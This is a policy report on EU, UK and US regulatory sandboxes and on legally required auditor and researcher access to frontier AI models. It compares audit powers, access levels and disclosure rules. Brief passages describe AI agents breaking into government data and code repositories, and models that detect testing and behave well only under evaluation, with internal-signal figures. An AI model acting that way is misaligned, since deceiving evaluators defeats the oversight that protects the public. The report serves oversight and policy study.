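# Regulatory sandboxes and legally required researcher access to frontier AI models

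## What sandboxes, audits and researcher access are

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company tests a new product for a limited time, with a regulator's guidance and sometimes with relief from certain rules. Companies normally enter one by choice. Under required access, a law obliges a company to open its product, and often its records, to people outside it. Legislators are now considering both for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Several laws identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, often more than 10^26 operations. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models.

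Should the law require developers to give independent researchers and auditors access, and what would anyone learn from it that they don't learn now? These questions became pressing in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into government data and outside code repositories. At present, developers mostly decide who gets access. They largely control what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

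### The two instruments compared

Regulatory sandboxes began in 2016 in British regulation of financial technology, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. *Measures in Support of Innovation*, the EU AI Act's chapter on sandboxes, describes a controlled setting in which a company can develop, train and test an innovative AI system under a written plan that it agrees with the authority. A system is an application that a company builds around a model, the trained network, by adding an interface, filters and data. A sandbox may therefore examine a hiring tool without examining the model underneath it.

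Required access has no equally settled definition. In its simplest form, a statute specifies which developers it covers, who gets access, and what the developers must show them. Under voluntary access, a developer grants access by agreement and can refuse, limit or end it. Most outside testing of unreleased frontier models has been voluntary.

| | Regulatory sandbox | Required access |
|---|---|---|
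| Who starts the process | The company applies | The statute, or someone with a right under it |
| Who looks at the model | The regulator, plus anyone the regulator admits | Whoever the statute names |
| What they may see | What the company and the regulator agree in the plan | What the statute or an official order specifies |
| Who receives the findings | The company and the regulator | The regulator, the public or both, as the statute provides |
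| If the company refuses | It stays outside, under the ordinary rules | It breaks the law and risks a penalty |

Sandboxes in the EU rely heavily on companies' consent. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 58*, they are open to any company that applies and meets the selection criteria. When the testing ends, the authority writes an exit report on what happened and what it learned. The European Commission may read the report only if the company agrees, and the public may read it only if both the company and the authority agree. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but it must still pay for any damage it causes to others. The authority can also suspend the tests if they reveal a significant risk that no measure can effectively reduce.

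A legislature can use sandboxes and legally required researcher access together. The EU AI Act lets national authorities running a sandbox "allow for the involvement of other actors within the AI ecosystem", which could include independent researchers the authority chooses to invite. The Act separately empowers the EU's AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. A country could also require access by law and use a sandbox to test the procedure before it binds everyone. The unsettled question is whether compulsion adds anything that voluntary programmes cannot provide.

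### Four kinds of outsider

At least four kinds of people might seek access to frontier AI models, and a law that grants access to one kind can exclude the others. Policy documents often group them all together as "third parties".

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the developer. Those powers vary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, contrasts the AI Office, which acts on a published statute, with an American executive order of June 2026 that provides for a voluntary government preview of new models above a classified threshold. Some government testers are not regulators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, which developers can decline without breaking any rule.

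*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that they are accurate or meet a stated standard. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, as in corporate accounting, and critics see this as a conflict of interest. Several American states have begun to write rules for "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that the state would license or designate to do this work.

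An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, whether or not there is a standard to test against. Well-known examples are METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. An evaluator might test whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software, whereas an auditor would check whether the company ran the tests that its safety policy promised. One organisation may do both. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developers' expertise. That role is useful, but the developer remains the client. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

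An independent researcher is a scholar or civil-society investigator who chooses the research question and has not been hired by the developer. This person has the weakest position of the four. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers decide who gets access through their own programmes, which lets them favour research that suits internal priorities or threatens the business less. Researchers who test released models outside these programmes risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from both.

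A law can help one of these groups and leave out another. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. Such a requirement creates work for auditors, but it does not by itself give access to a university researcher who wants to study, for example, how a model responds to users in mental distress. Audit standards may not cover that subject.

Outsiders who take part in an evaluation may still have little control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 international test of AI agents in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no record shows Kenya running a model. The paper defines an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can decide for themselves which methods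 to use and what the results mean, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. It adds two practical conditions, that evaluators have the means to run and repeat the tests and that they can continue the work over time. A statute that grants access without addressing publication would not meet the paper's definition.

### What an outsider can see

Researchers sort access to a model into three levels, with names borrowed from software testing.

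With black-box access, an outsider can only enter requests and read the outputs. This is enough to test whether a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack will help when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this level as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) accept that queries are useful but argue that they leave too much unseen. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for any audit but insufficient for a rigorous one.

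Grey-box access also shows testers some internal signals, such as the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word fragment before picking one. A black-box tester sees only the fragments the model picks. With the probabilities, a tester can estimate how likely the model was to give a dangerous answer that it did not give. If the chance of that answer is one in ten thousand, a black-box tester would need about ten thousand attempts on average to see it once, whereas the probabilities can reveal it in far fewer. An answer that unlikely can still come up often when a model answers millions of people a day.

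White-box access is access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while producing an answer), usually with the ability to train it further. Evaluators need this access to check, for example, whether a model's internal state carries a signal that it is being tested when its written reasoning does not mention a test. This matters because a model that behaves well only when tested will pass and then misbehave in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview and found such unspoken signs at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for cases where the model's written reasoning referred to a test. Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from deeper access, but the figures come from Anthropic's own analysis, and an outsider who could only query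 the model could not have produced the 6.5% figure.

Sources draw the boundaries between these levels differently. Casper and colleagues count further training as a white-box technique, while *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study, puts it in the grey-box tier. Experts also disagree about where the model's written reasoning belongs. A statute that promised only "grey-box access" would invite disputes over what that includes, so a careful drafter would list each function. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model through a controlled channel without obtaining a copy of the weights.

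Much of the evidence an audit needs comes from outside the model. Brundage and colleagues list system logs, incident reports, internal risk assessments, records of how the company used its computing power, board minutes and interviews with staff. Testing the model can't show whether a safety team warned against a release and who overruled it, but an email thread might. Such records also let the auditor check whether the company has shown its whole record or only a flattering part of it.

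Time also limits what evaluators can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate dimension of access, alongside the model and the information about it, because an evaluator with a week cannot design new tests, find the errors in them and run them again. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

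### Before release, after release and inside the company

Only access before release can change the decision to release. It also lets evaluators test versions without the usual safeguards, to find out what the model could do if those safeguards failed. Outsiders who have to wait for the public product must work within its filters and its limits on the number of requests, and Charnock and colleagues point out that both can hide the true extent of a dangerous ability.

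Access after release lets researchers study different things, such as how people use the model, which safeguards they get around and what goes wrong. Researchers can also check whether older findings still hold. Developers update their models often, and a finding about one version is weak evidence about the next, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue for as long as a model is in use.

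A developer may keep a powerful model for its own research or give it only to a few selected customers. Outsiders who test public products will learn nothing about such a model, and a legal duty that begins at public release will not cover it. AI agents that write a developer's code and run its experiments can do harm from inside the company, so how a law defines when the duty begins may determine whether it covers the models that most worry its supporters.

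### Transparency and early detection

Supporters of required access promise two results, and it is possible to check for each.

Transparency here means that the public or a regulator learns something the developer had not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues use the word only for information that reaches everyone. Their caution is sensible, because a confidential report to a regulator may improve enforcement without telling customers or voters anything new. Evidence that access increases transparency should therefore show who learned something and that the information was new. An outside report that repeats the developer's published results does not meet this standard.

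Early detection means finding a hazard before it causes serious harm, or before the developer would have found or disclosed it. The second criterion is demanding because it depends on what would have happened without the outsider. If the developer's staff had already found a fault and were repairing it, an outsider who also finds it has confirmed their finding rather than detected the fault early.

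Early detection and transparency can occur separately. British and American government testers have found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed, which is early detection even when the public never sees the details. An auditor who finds a two-year-old incident in a company's files provides transparency but no early warning. Reports that find no danger are the hardest to interpret, because the model may be safe or the evaluator may have seen too little to notice a problem. Readers can tell which only if the report states what access the evaluator had.

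## Regulatory sandboxes, their rules and their results

A regulatory sandbox gives a regulator access to a product before it is finished, which should help catch hazards early. How well that works depends on the rules about who enters, what the regulator may look at and who is told afterwards. Articles 57 to 59 of the EU's AI Act set detailed rules of this kind for AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended parts of them in July 2026, so earlier commentary is out of date on several points.

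### From application to exit report

A company that wants to sell a tool for ranking job applicants across Europe must first complete a conformity assessment, because the Act treats this use as high-risk. The assessment is a documented check that the product meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, regards companies in this position as the obvious audience for a sandbox, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that Article 57 does not limit sandboxes to high-risk systems.

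Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, a company applies to the authority that runs the sandbox, either alone or with a customer that plans to use the product. The authority has three months to decide. Small firms and start-ups enter free, apart from exceptional costs. Larger companies may have to pay under the Commission's draft of the detailed rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

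The two sides then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods of the tests. Under the plan, the company might run the ranking tool on old applications and compare how it ranks men and women with similar records. If the company also wants to try the tool on real applicants, the July amendment puts the plan for those trials in the same document.

During the tests, the authority explains what the law requires. It also helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and considers whether the company's remedies work. If the system uses personal data, the national data protection authority also supervises the tests.

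Article 59, which the July amendment left unchanged, contains one real relaxation of the ordinary rules. It lets a developer reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a listed public interest, such as public health or transport safety. Anonymous or synthetic data must also be inadequate for the task, the personal data must stay in an isolated environment, and the developer must delete it when the project ends. Ahern doubts that the exemption will draw many applicants, because it looks burdensome to use.

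The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed, and present it with the exit report in its conformity assessment. The assessors must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up the procedure "to a reasonable extent", but they don't have to accept the sandbox's conclusions. Ahern considers this a weak reward, because a company that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards, once these exist, will get a legal presumption that its product complies. A sandbox cannot grant that presumption. Luxembourg plans to offer an "assurance of compliance" instead and leave formal approval to the independent assessors.

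The protection from fines covers the AI Act. It also covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for those laws took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. Participants must still comply with all of these laws. On Ahern's reading, an authority could still declare a participant in breach of the Act without fining it. An applicant harmed by the tool during a live trial could also sue. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance for sandbox tests, which is how Britain dealt with liability for automated vehicles.

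### What reaches people outside the sandbox

The exit report contains the detail an outsider would want, but neither the Commission nor the public can read it without the company's consent. The amended Article 57, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, provides two other channels that don't require that consent.

The first applies only when an authority suspends a test because it can find no effective remedy for a significant risk. The authority must then inform the AI Office. Article 57 requires no such notice if the company repairs the fault. The AI Office therefore hears promptly about hazards that stop a project, but may hear nothing for months about a serious one that the sandbox caught and the company fixed. This hardly matters for early detection, since the fault is gone, but it could matter a good deal to other companies whose products have the same fault.

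The second channel is the annual report, which each authority must send to the AI Office and publish online, either in full or as an abstract. It covers results, incidents and lessons learned, and the first is due a year after the sandbox opens. An abstract can be very short, and Article 57 sets no minimum for what the public version must contain about any single product. For projects that reuse personal data under Article 59, the authority must also publish a short summary of the project, its aims and its expected results. This summary need not describe any faults that the tests reveal.

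These gaps follow from what the drafters wanted. Article 57 lists the purposes of sandboxes as legal certainty, the sharing of good practice, innovation and competitiveness, regulatory learning, and faster access to the EU market. The authority looks for risks during the tests, but the listed purposes don't include discovering hazards or public disclosure.

Article 58 tells the Commission to write detailed rules that make it easier for "individual researchers", laboratories, standards bodies and centres of excellence to take part, with the stated aim of encouraging cooperation between the public and private sectors. A researcher can therefore join a project if the authority allows it, but neither article gives them a right to enter, to choose the research question or to publish the results. A researcher inside an EU sandbox would thus not count as independent by the standard that Adan and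 colleagues propose.

### Deadlines, and the line between systems and models

The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The amended text moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A state can meet this requirement alone, jointly with others, or by joining an existing sandbox that gives its companies equivalent coverage.

The duties for systems such as the ranking tool now begin on 2 December 2027. If a country waits until the new deadline to open its sandbox and then takes the full three months to answer an application, the company will have about one month for testing before those duties apply.

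The Commission has also been slow to issue its detailed rules. It published a draft in December 2025, but Marcelin found in April 2026 that it had still not adopted the final version, so national authorities had to hire staff and design procedures on their own. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, describes the draft as a common set of rules for setting up, running and supervising every sandbox under the Act.

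The most relevant change for frontier developers is that the AI Office may now set up its own EU-level sandbox, though the final law does not require it to. According to the Council of the European Union's summary of the 2025 proposal for the amendment, the AI Office was expected to open one from 2028.

An EU-level sandbox would cover the systems that the AI Office supervises. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for certain regulated products and for uses such as critical infrastructure and the courts. A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model would normally qualify, but the model alone would not, because the sandbox articles apply to AI systems rather than models. Testing the chatbot would also test the underlying model and might reveal dangerous behaviour. However, the sandbox plan would concern the chatbot, and the articles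 would not require the company to hand over the model's weights or a version without safeguards.

Frontier developers have another reason to see little point in applying. *Testbed Europe* explains that the Act exempts much research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market, but not trials in real-world conditions. A developer that tests an unreleased model in its own laboratory therefore gains little from a promise of immunity from fines. The AI Office must also give smaller companies priority in its sandbox, which puts frontier developers behind them.

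### The Council recommendation and schemes elsewhere

On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a recommendation covering sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation sets out common principles on who may take part, who is liable, how authorities protect confidential information and intellectual property, and how products then move to the market. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and it encourages cross-border sandboxes. Unlike the AI Act, it includes the possibility of temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

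The proposed Council recommendation will probably have little effect on AI sandboxes. Council recommendations are not binding, and the Commission designed this one for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Rådsrekommandasjon om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser*, a Norwegian page on the proposal. The AI Act already covers AI sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as more than administrative coordination and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The most useful part here may be the plan for joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, since governments have set up many of them without measuring much. The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Dutch government note in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

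British and American schemes focus more on relief from existing rules. In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could try AI products while the government temporarily changed or suspended particular regulations, and then asked for evidence on how to run it. In the US, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would let an AI company ask the White House's science office for a two-year waiver of a federal rule, renewable up to a total of ten years.

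Two American states, Utah and Texas, have enacted sandbox laws. Utah's 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which signs agreements that can reduce a company's fines or give it time to correct a breach. The office's first partner was ElizaChat, which was building a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The Texas law, in force since January 2026, lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months. During the test, the state cannot punish the company for breaking the waived rules, and the company must file quarterly reports.

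All four schemes suit a company whose product conflicts with an existing rule, such as one that allows only licensed professionals to give certain kinds of advice. A company that trains a general-purpose model seldom has this problem, because few rules stop it from training or testing the model. The schemes also give independent researchers no right to examine what a participant is testing.

### What financial sandboxes achieved

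Regulatory sandboxes have the longest record in financial technology. Ahern traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. By 2024 about 70% of EU member states had a financial sandbox, but Ahern reports that there is little research on whether they work.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported early results from its sandbox in the *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). It received 146 applications for the first two groups and accepted 50 firms, 41 of which went on to test. Around 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. The regulator was reporting on its own programme, and firms that apply to a sandbox and are selected are likely to be more promising than the average start-up.

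Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020). They found that British financial technology firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%. The result held when they compared early entrants with later ones. This comparison is more persuasive because both groups had passed the regulator's selection, but it can't exclude the possibility that the earlier entrants were already better prepared to raise money.

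The finding supports the claim that sandboxes help small firms. Investors apparently see less legal risk in a company that has spent months with its regulator, or they treat its admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality. But Ahern cites a 2020 World Bank review in which policymakers gave mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition. The review also found that sandboxes take a lot of staff time to help a few chosen firms, while simpler advice services can reach many more.

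No study in this literature seems to have counted hazards. Supervisors imposed safeguards, such as having qualified advisers check automated financial advice, and these may well have prevented harm. But fundraising measures what investors think, and a sandbox place can help a firm raise money whether or not its product is safe. Ahern reports that scholars are concerned about "risk-washing", in which customers mistake participation for the regulator's assurance that a product is safe.

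### What privacy sandboxes published

Data protection authorities have been much more open. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office began its sandbox in 2019, chose ten participants from 64 applicants, and has published reports on individual projects as they finished. The sandbox was not limited to start-ups, and its first group included Heathrow Airport and NHS Digital, which then ran the English health service's data systems. France's authority followed in 2021 with projects in digital health. It gives participants legal advice but does not exempt them from data protection law.

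Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, runs a sandbox specifically for AI and publishes exit reports on its projects. One participant, the national welfare agency NAV, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The project concluded that NAV probably had a legal basis for using such a tool to support its staff, but that its legal basis for training the tool on citizens' data was doubtful. The sandbox found this legal problem before launch, but that is little evidence of whether a sandbox would detect a dangerous capability in a model.

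Another Norwegian case is closer to frontier AI. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology used the sandbox to study Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that runs on large language models. Copilot can search any file an employee has permission to open, so if an organisation has been careless with permissions, employees may come across personal information that was previously hard to find. The university and Datatilsynet published this finding for other organisations to use. The university entered the sandbox as a customer, without Microsoft having to take part. A customer's study can reveal a good deal about how a model behaves in a workplace, but it gives no access to the model's internals or to unreleased versions.

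Cullen International (2024) lists similar programmes in other countries: a planned Danish sandbox for companies and public bodies that use AI, a Swedish pilot to prepare the public sector for the AI Act, and a British advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, in which several regulators answer questions together. All of them aim to help organisations comply with the law.

### The first sandboxes under the AI Act

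Ahern surveyed public information on all the member states' preparations as of June 2025. Only Spain had a sandbox running. Five states were actively preparing one, four had declared their intentions, and sixteen had published no detailed plans. Greece, the remaining member state, appears in none of these groups. All the states that had made a start, except Croatia and Finland, already had experience with financial sandboxes. Germany was among the sixteen without detailed plans, but its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has since described a pilot project that simulates a sandbox.

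Spain took applications from December 2024 to the end of January 2025 and began testing in April. It received 44 applications and accepted 12 projects, with innovation or technical complexity counting for 20% of the selection score. The organisers wanted a range of high-risk uses so that the authorities would learn about many sectors at once. The accepted projects included tools for credit scoring, age verification, facial recognition, screening job candidates and transcribing emergency calls. Others looked for incidents in crowds, protected data flows in electricity distribution, or monitored patients by telephone. None of the projects Ahern describes is a general-purpose model.

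The main published result so far is a set of guidelines on complying with the Act, which the Spanish AI authority issued in December 2025. According to Marcelin, they drew on this first experience. The guidelines clarify the law even for companies that never entered the sandbox, but the public cannot learn from them whether the facial recognition system misidentified people. Neither Ahern nor Marcelin reports a hazard found in any of the 12 projects. Ahern was writing only a few months after testing began, so the lack of reported hazards is weak evidence about what the supervisors saw.

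### Why large developers may stay out

The record fits the claim that sandboxes help small firms and clarify the law but rarely reach frontier developers. This is partly because lawmakers intended it. The Act gives small companies free entry and priority, and the Spanish organisers were looking for high-risk applications. The 12 Spanish projects don't show that OpenAI or Google would refuse an invitation, because there is no record of anyone inviting them.

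Still, there are reasons to expect a refusal. Advisers on the AI Act told Ahern that larger companies with good lawyers and strong testing teams may go straight to conformity assessment, since a sandbox could lengthen and duplicate the work. Ahern rightly calls this evidence anecdotal, but it fits the companies' incentives. A large company can pay for private testing, and it can run its own real-world trials under Article 60 without joining a sandbox. The July amendment extended Article 60 to more kinds of product, which makes that alternative more attractive.

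Companies also worry that they may have to show algorithms and trade secrets to an authority that also deals with their competitors. They may also fear that officials who inspect their systems will dislike what they find and suspend the tests. This second fear could make voluntary sandboxes less useful for early detection, because a company that knows or suspects a serious fault in its product has the most reason to stay away.

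Sandboxes are also limited by when they take place. In guidance cited by Ahern, the OECD considers them most useful for products that are nearly ready for the market. That is early enough to stop a bad hiring tool before anyone loses a job because of it. But a sandbox that starts only once there is a product will miss any months in which a frontier developer uses a new model only internally.

### The case for closed doors

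Defenders of sandboxes can reply that they work because they are confidential. A company that trusts the authority to keep its disclosures private may send engineers instead of lawyers, and those engineers may discuss tests that failed. Spain promised its participants "permanent confidentiality" for business plans, trade secrets and data. A regulator with little experience of AI may learn more from months of contact with a dozen development teams than from published documents.

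It would be hard to dismiss this argument, but nobody appears to have measured the candour on which it depends. 

The privacy sandboxes are also evidence against the claim that publication deters all participants, since British and Norwegian participants have accepted public reports on their projects. But these reports mostly discuss legal questions, and regulators can leave out commercial details without making them much less useful. A report on how to get around a frontier model's safeguards would be harder to publish safely.

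A reasonable compromise would be to publish what the authority tested, what kinds of fault it found and whether the company fixed them, while protecting trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Article 57 already allows this if the authority and the company agree. A legislature could make such a summary a condition of entry, though this might deter some applicants.

### Shopping for a lenient sandbox

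Both Marcelin and Ahern worry that companies will choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. Companies have a motive to do so because, under the Act, participation in one member state's sandbox must carry the same legal effects throughout the EU. A company could look for an authority with few experts or a reputation for being friendly to technology, and then use that authority's exit report across the EU. Ahern points to data protection, where national authorities have applied a single EU law in different ways.

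There is no evidence yet that companies are doing this with AI sandboxes, and there could hardly be any while Spain had the only one. Some choice between countries may even be useful. A company might prefer a sandbox whose staff answer quickly and understand the technology, which would give other authorities a reason to improve. The independent assessors are also a partial check, since they can reach their own view of a product whatever the exit report contains. Common rules from the Commission would help more, if national authorities have the staff to apply them.

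A frontier developer would generally have no national sandboxes to choose between for a system built on its own general-purpose model. National sandboxes are for systems under national supervision, and the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model. The developer could enter the AI Office's sandbox, if the AI Office ever opens one, or stay out of sandboxes altogether.

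## Laws and bills that require access

Joining a sandbox is voluntary, but a law can require developers to let outsiders examine their models. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and model access under the EU AI Act. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than the Illinois law. All three provide for access by officials or by auditors whom the developer hires. None gives independent scholars a general right to examine frontier models, although a voluntary European code comes fairly close.

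### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law that regulates AI developers.

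The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a company must hire an outside auditor every year. The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Illinois will not license auditors, but auditors must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few auditors will be available at first. Accounting firms may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may have no audit experience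 or may lack the required independence.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own "frontier AI framework", a published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or an escape from the developer's control.

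A framework might state that the company will add safeguards once a model exceeds a certain score on a test of biological knowledge. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test and added the safeguards. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the score was sensible, so a company with a lax threshold could pass the audit.

The Act limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries, although both law firms describe the audit as a check on compliance with the whole Act. The audit therefore doesn't cover the separate duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An auditor could still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that.

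### What the Illinois auditor may see and the public may read

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy documents and require the auditor to read them on site. The clause doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the model. An auditor could argue that it needs both to answer some questions, but the developer could reply that people and working software aren't "materials".

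The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe and justify each redaction. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy even if they request the report.

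The audit should still produce some transparency in the strict sense. The auditor must describe every material departure from the Act's requirements and explain the company's reasons, and companies seldom volunteer such a list. The audit is less suited to early detection, because a yearly compliance review could easily arrive months after a dangerous model is released, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to test anything.

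The Act covers models that a company uses only internally, which many rules don't cover. The framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessment of those risks every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. The public won't see these summaries, since the Act exempts them from the state's freedom of information law.

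A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers a far smaller share. The penalty clause doesn't separately list withholding materials from the auditor, so to penalize it, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the Act requires.

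The Act also makes voluntary testing slightly easier. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, but giving an outsider access mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A developer can therefore give evaluators an unreleased model without triggering the reporting requirement.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is the most detailed American proposal for compulsory access. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader one, the Great American AI Act.

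The bill has not become law. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it is listed as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, and her colleague Don Beyer pressed House leaders to act on AI at once (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

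The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development, both measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. This would include a company that spends heavily on training but sells too little to fall under the Illinois revenue test. Starting a year after the bill becomes law, large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. The access clause is better than the Illinois one because it covers "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary", so the auditor could interview staff and would have a strong claim to examine the model. A developer that redacts the published report would have to give the government an unredacted copy.

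"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which is much harder than checking whether the developer kept its promises. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

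The verifier would ask for what it needs, and the developer would have to supply it promptly and without redactions. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials read it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is good enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send the government its own account, including the verifier's opinion.

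A verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days if it learns that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No other American text considered here links an outsider's finding so directly to a power to stop a model.

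Each report must also describe any material limits on what the verifier could see. Readers need this information before they trust a report that finds no danger. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted version, and officials could challenge redactions that seem too broad. Refusing access would cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a month-long refusal could cost $30 million.

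### Can a licensed verifier be independent?

The developer would choose its own verifier, and each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, so two competent verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer would prefer the more lenient one.

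To guard against this, the bill would require the Commerce Department to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence if it spotted the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Congress's audit agency would report each year on the number of verifiers and on threats to their independence.

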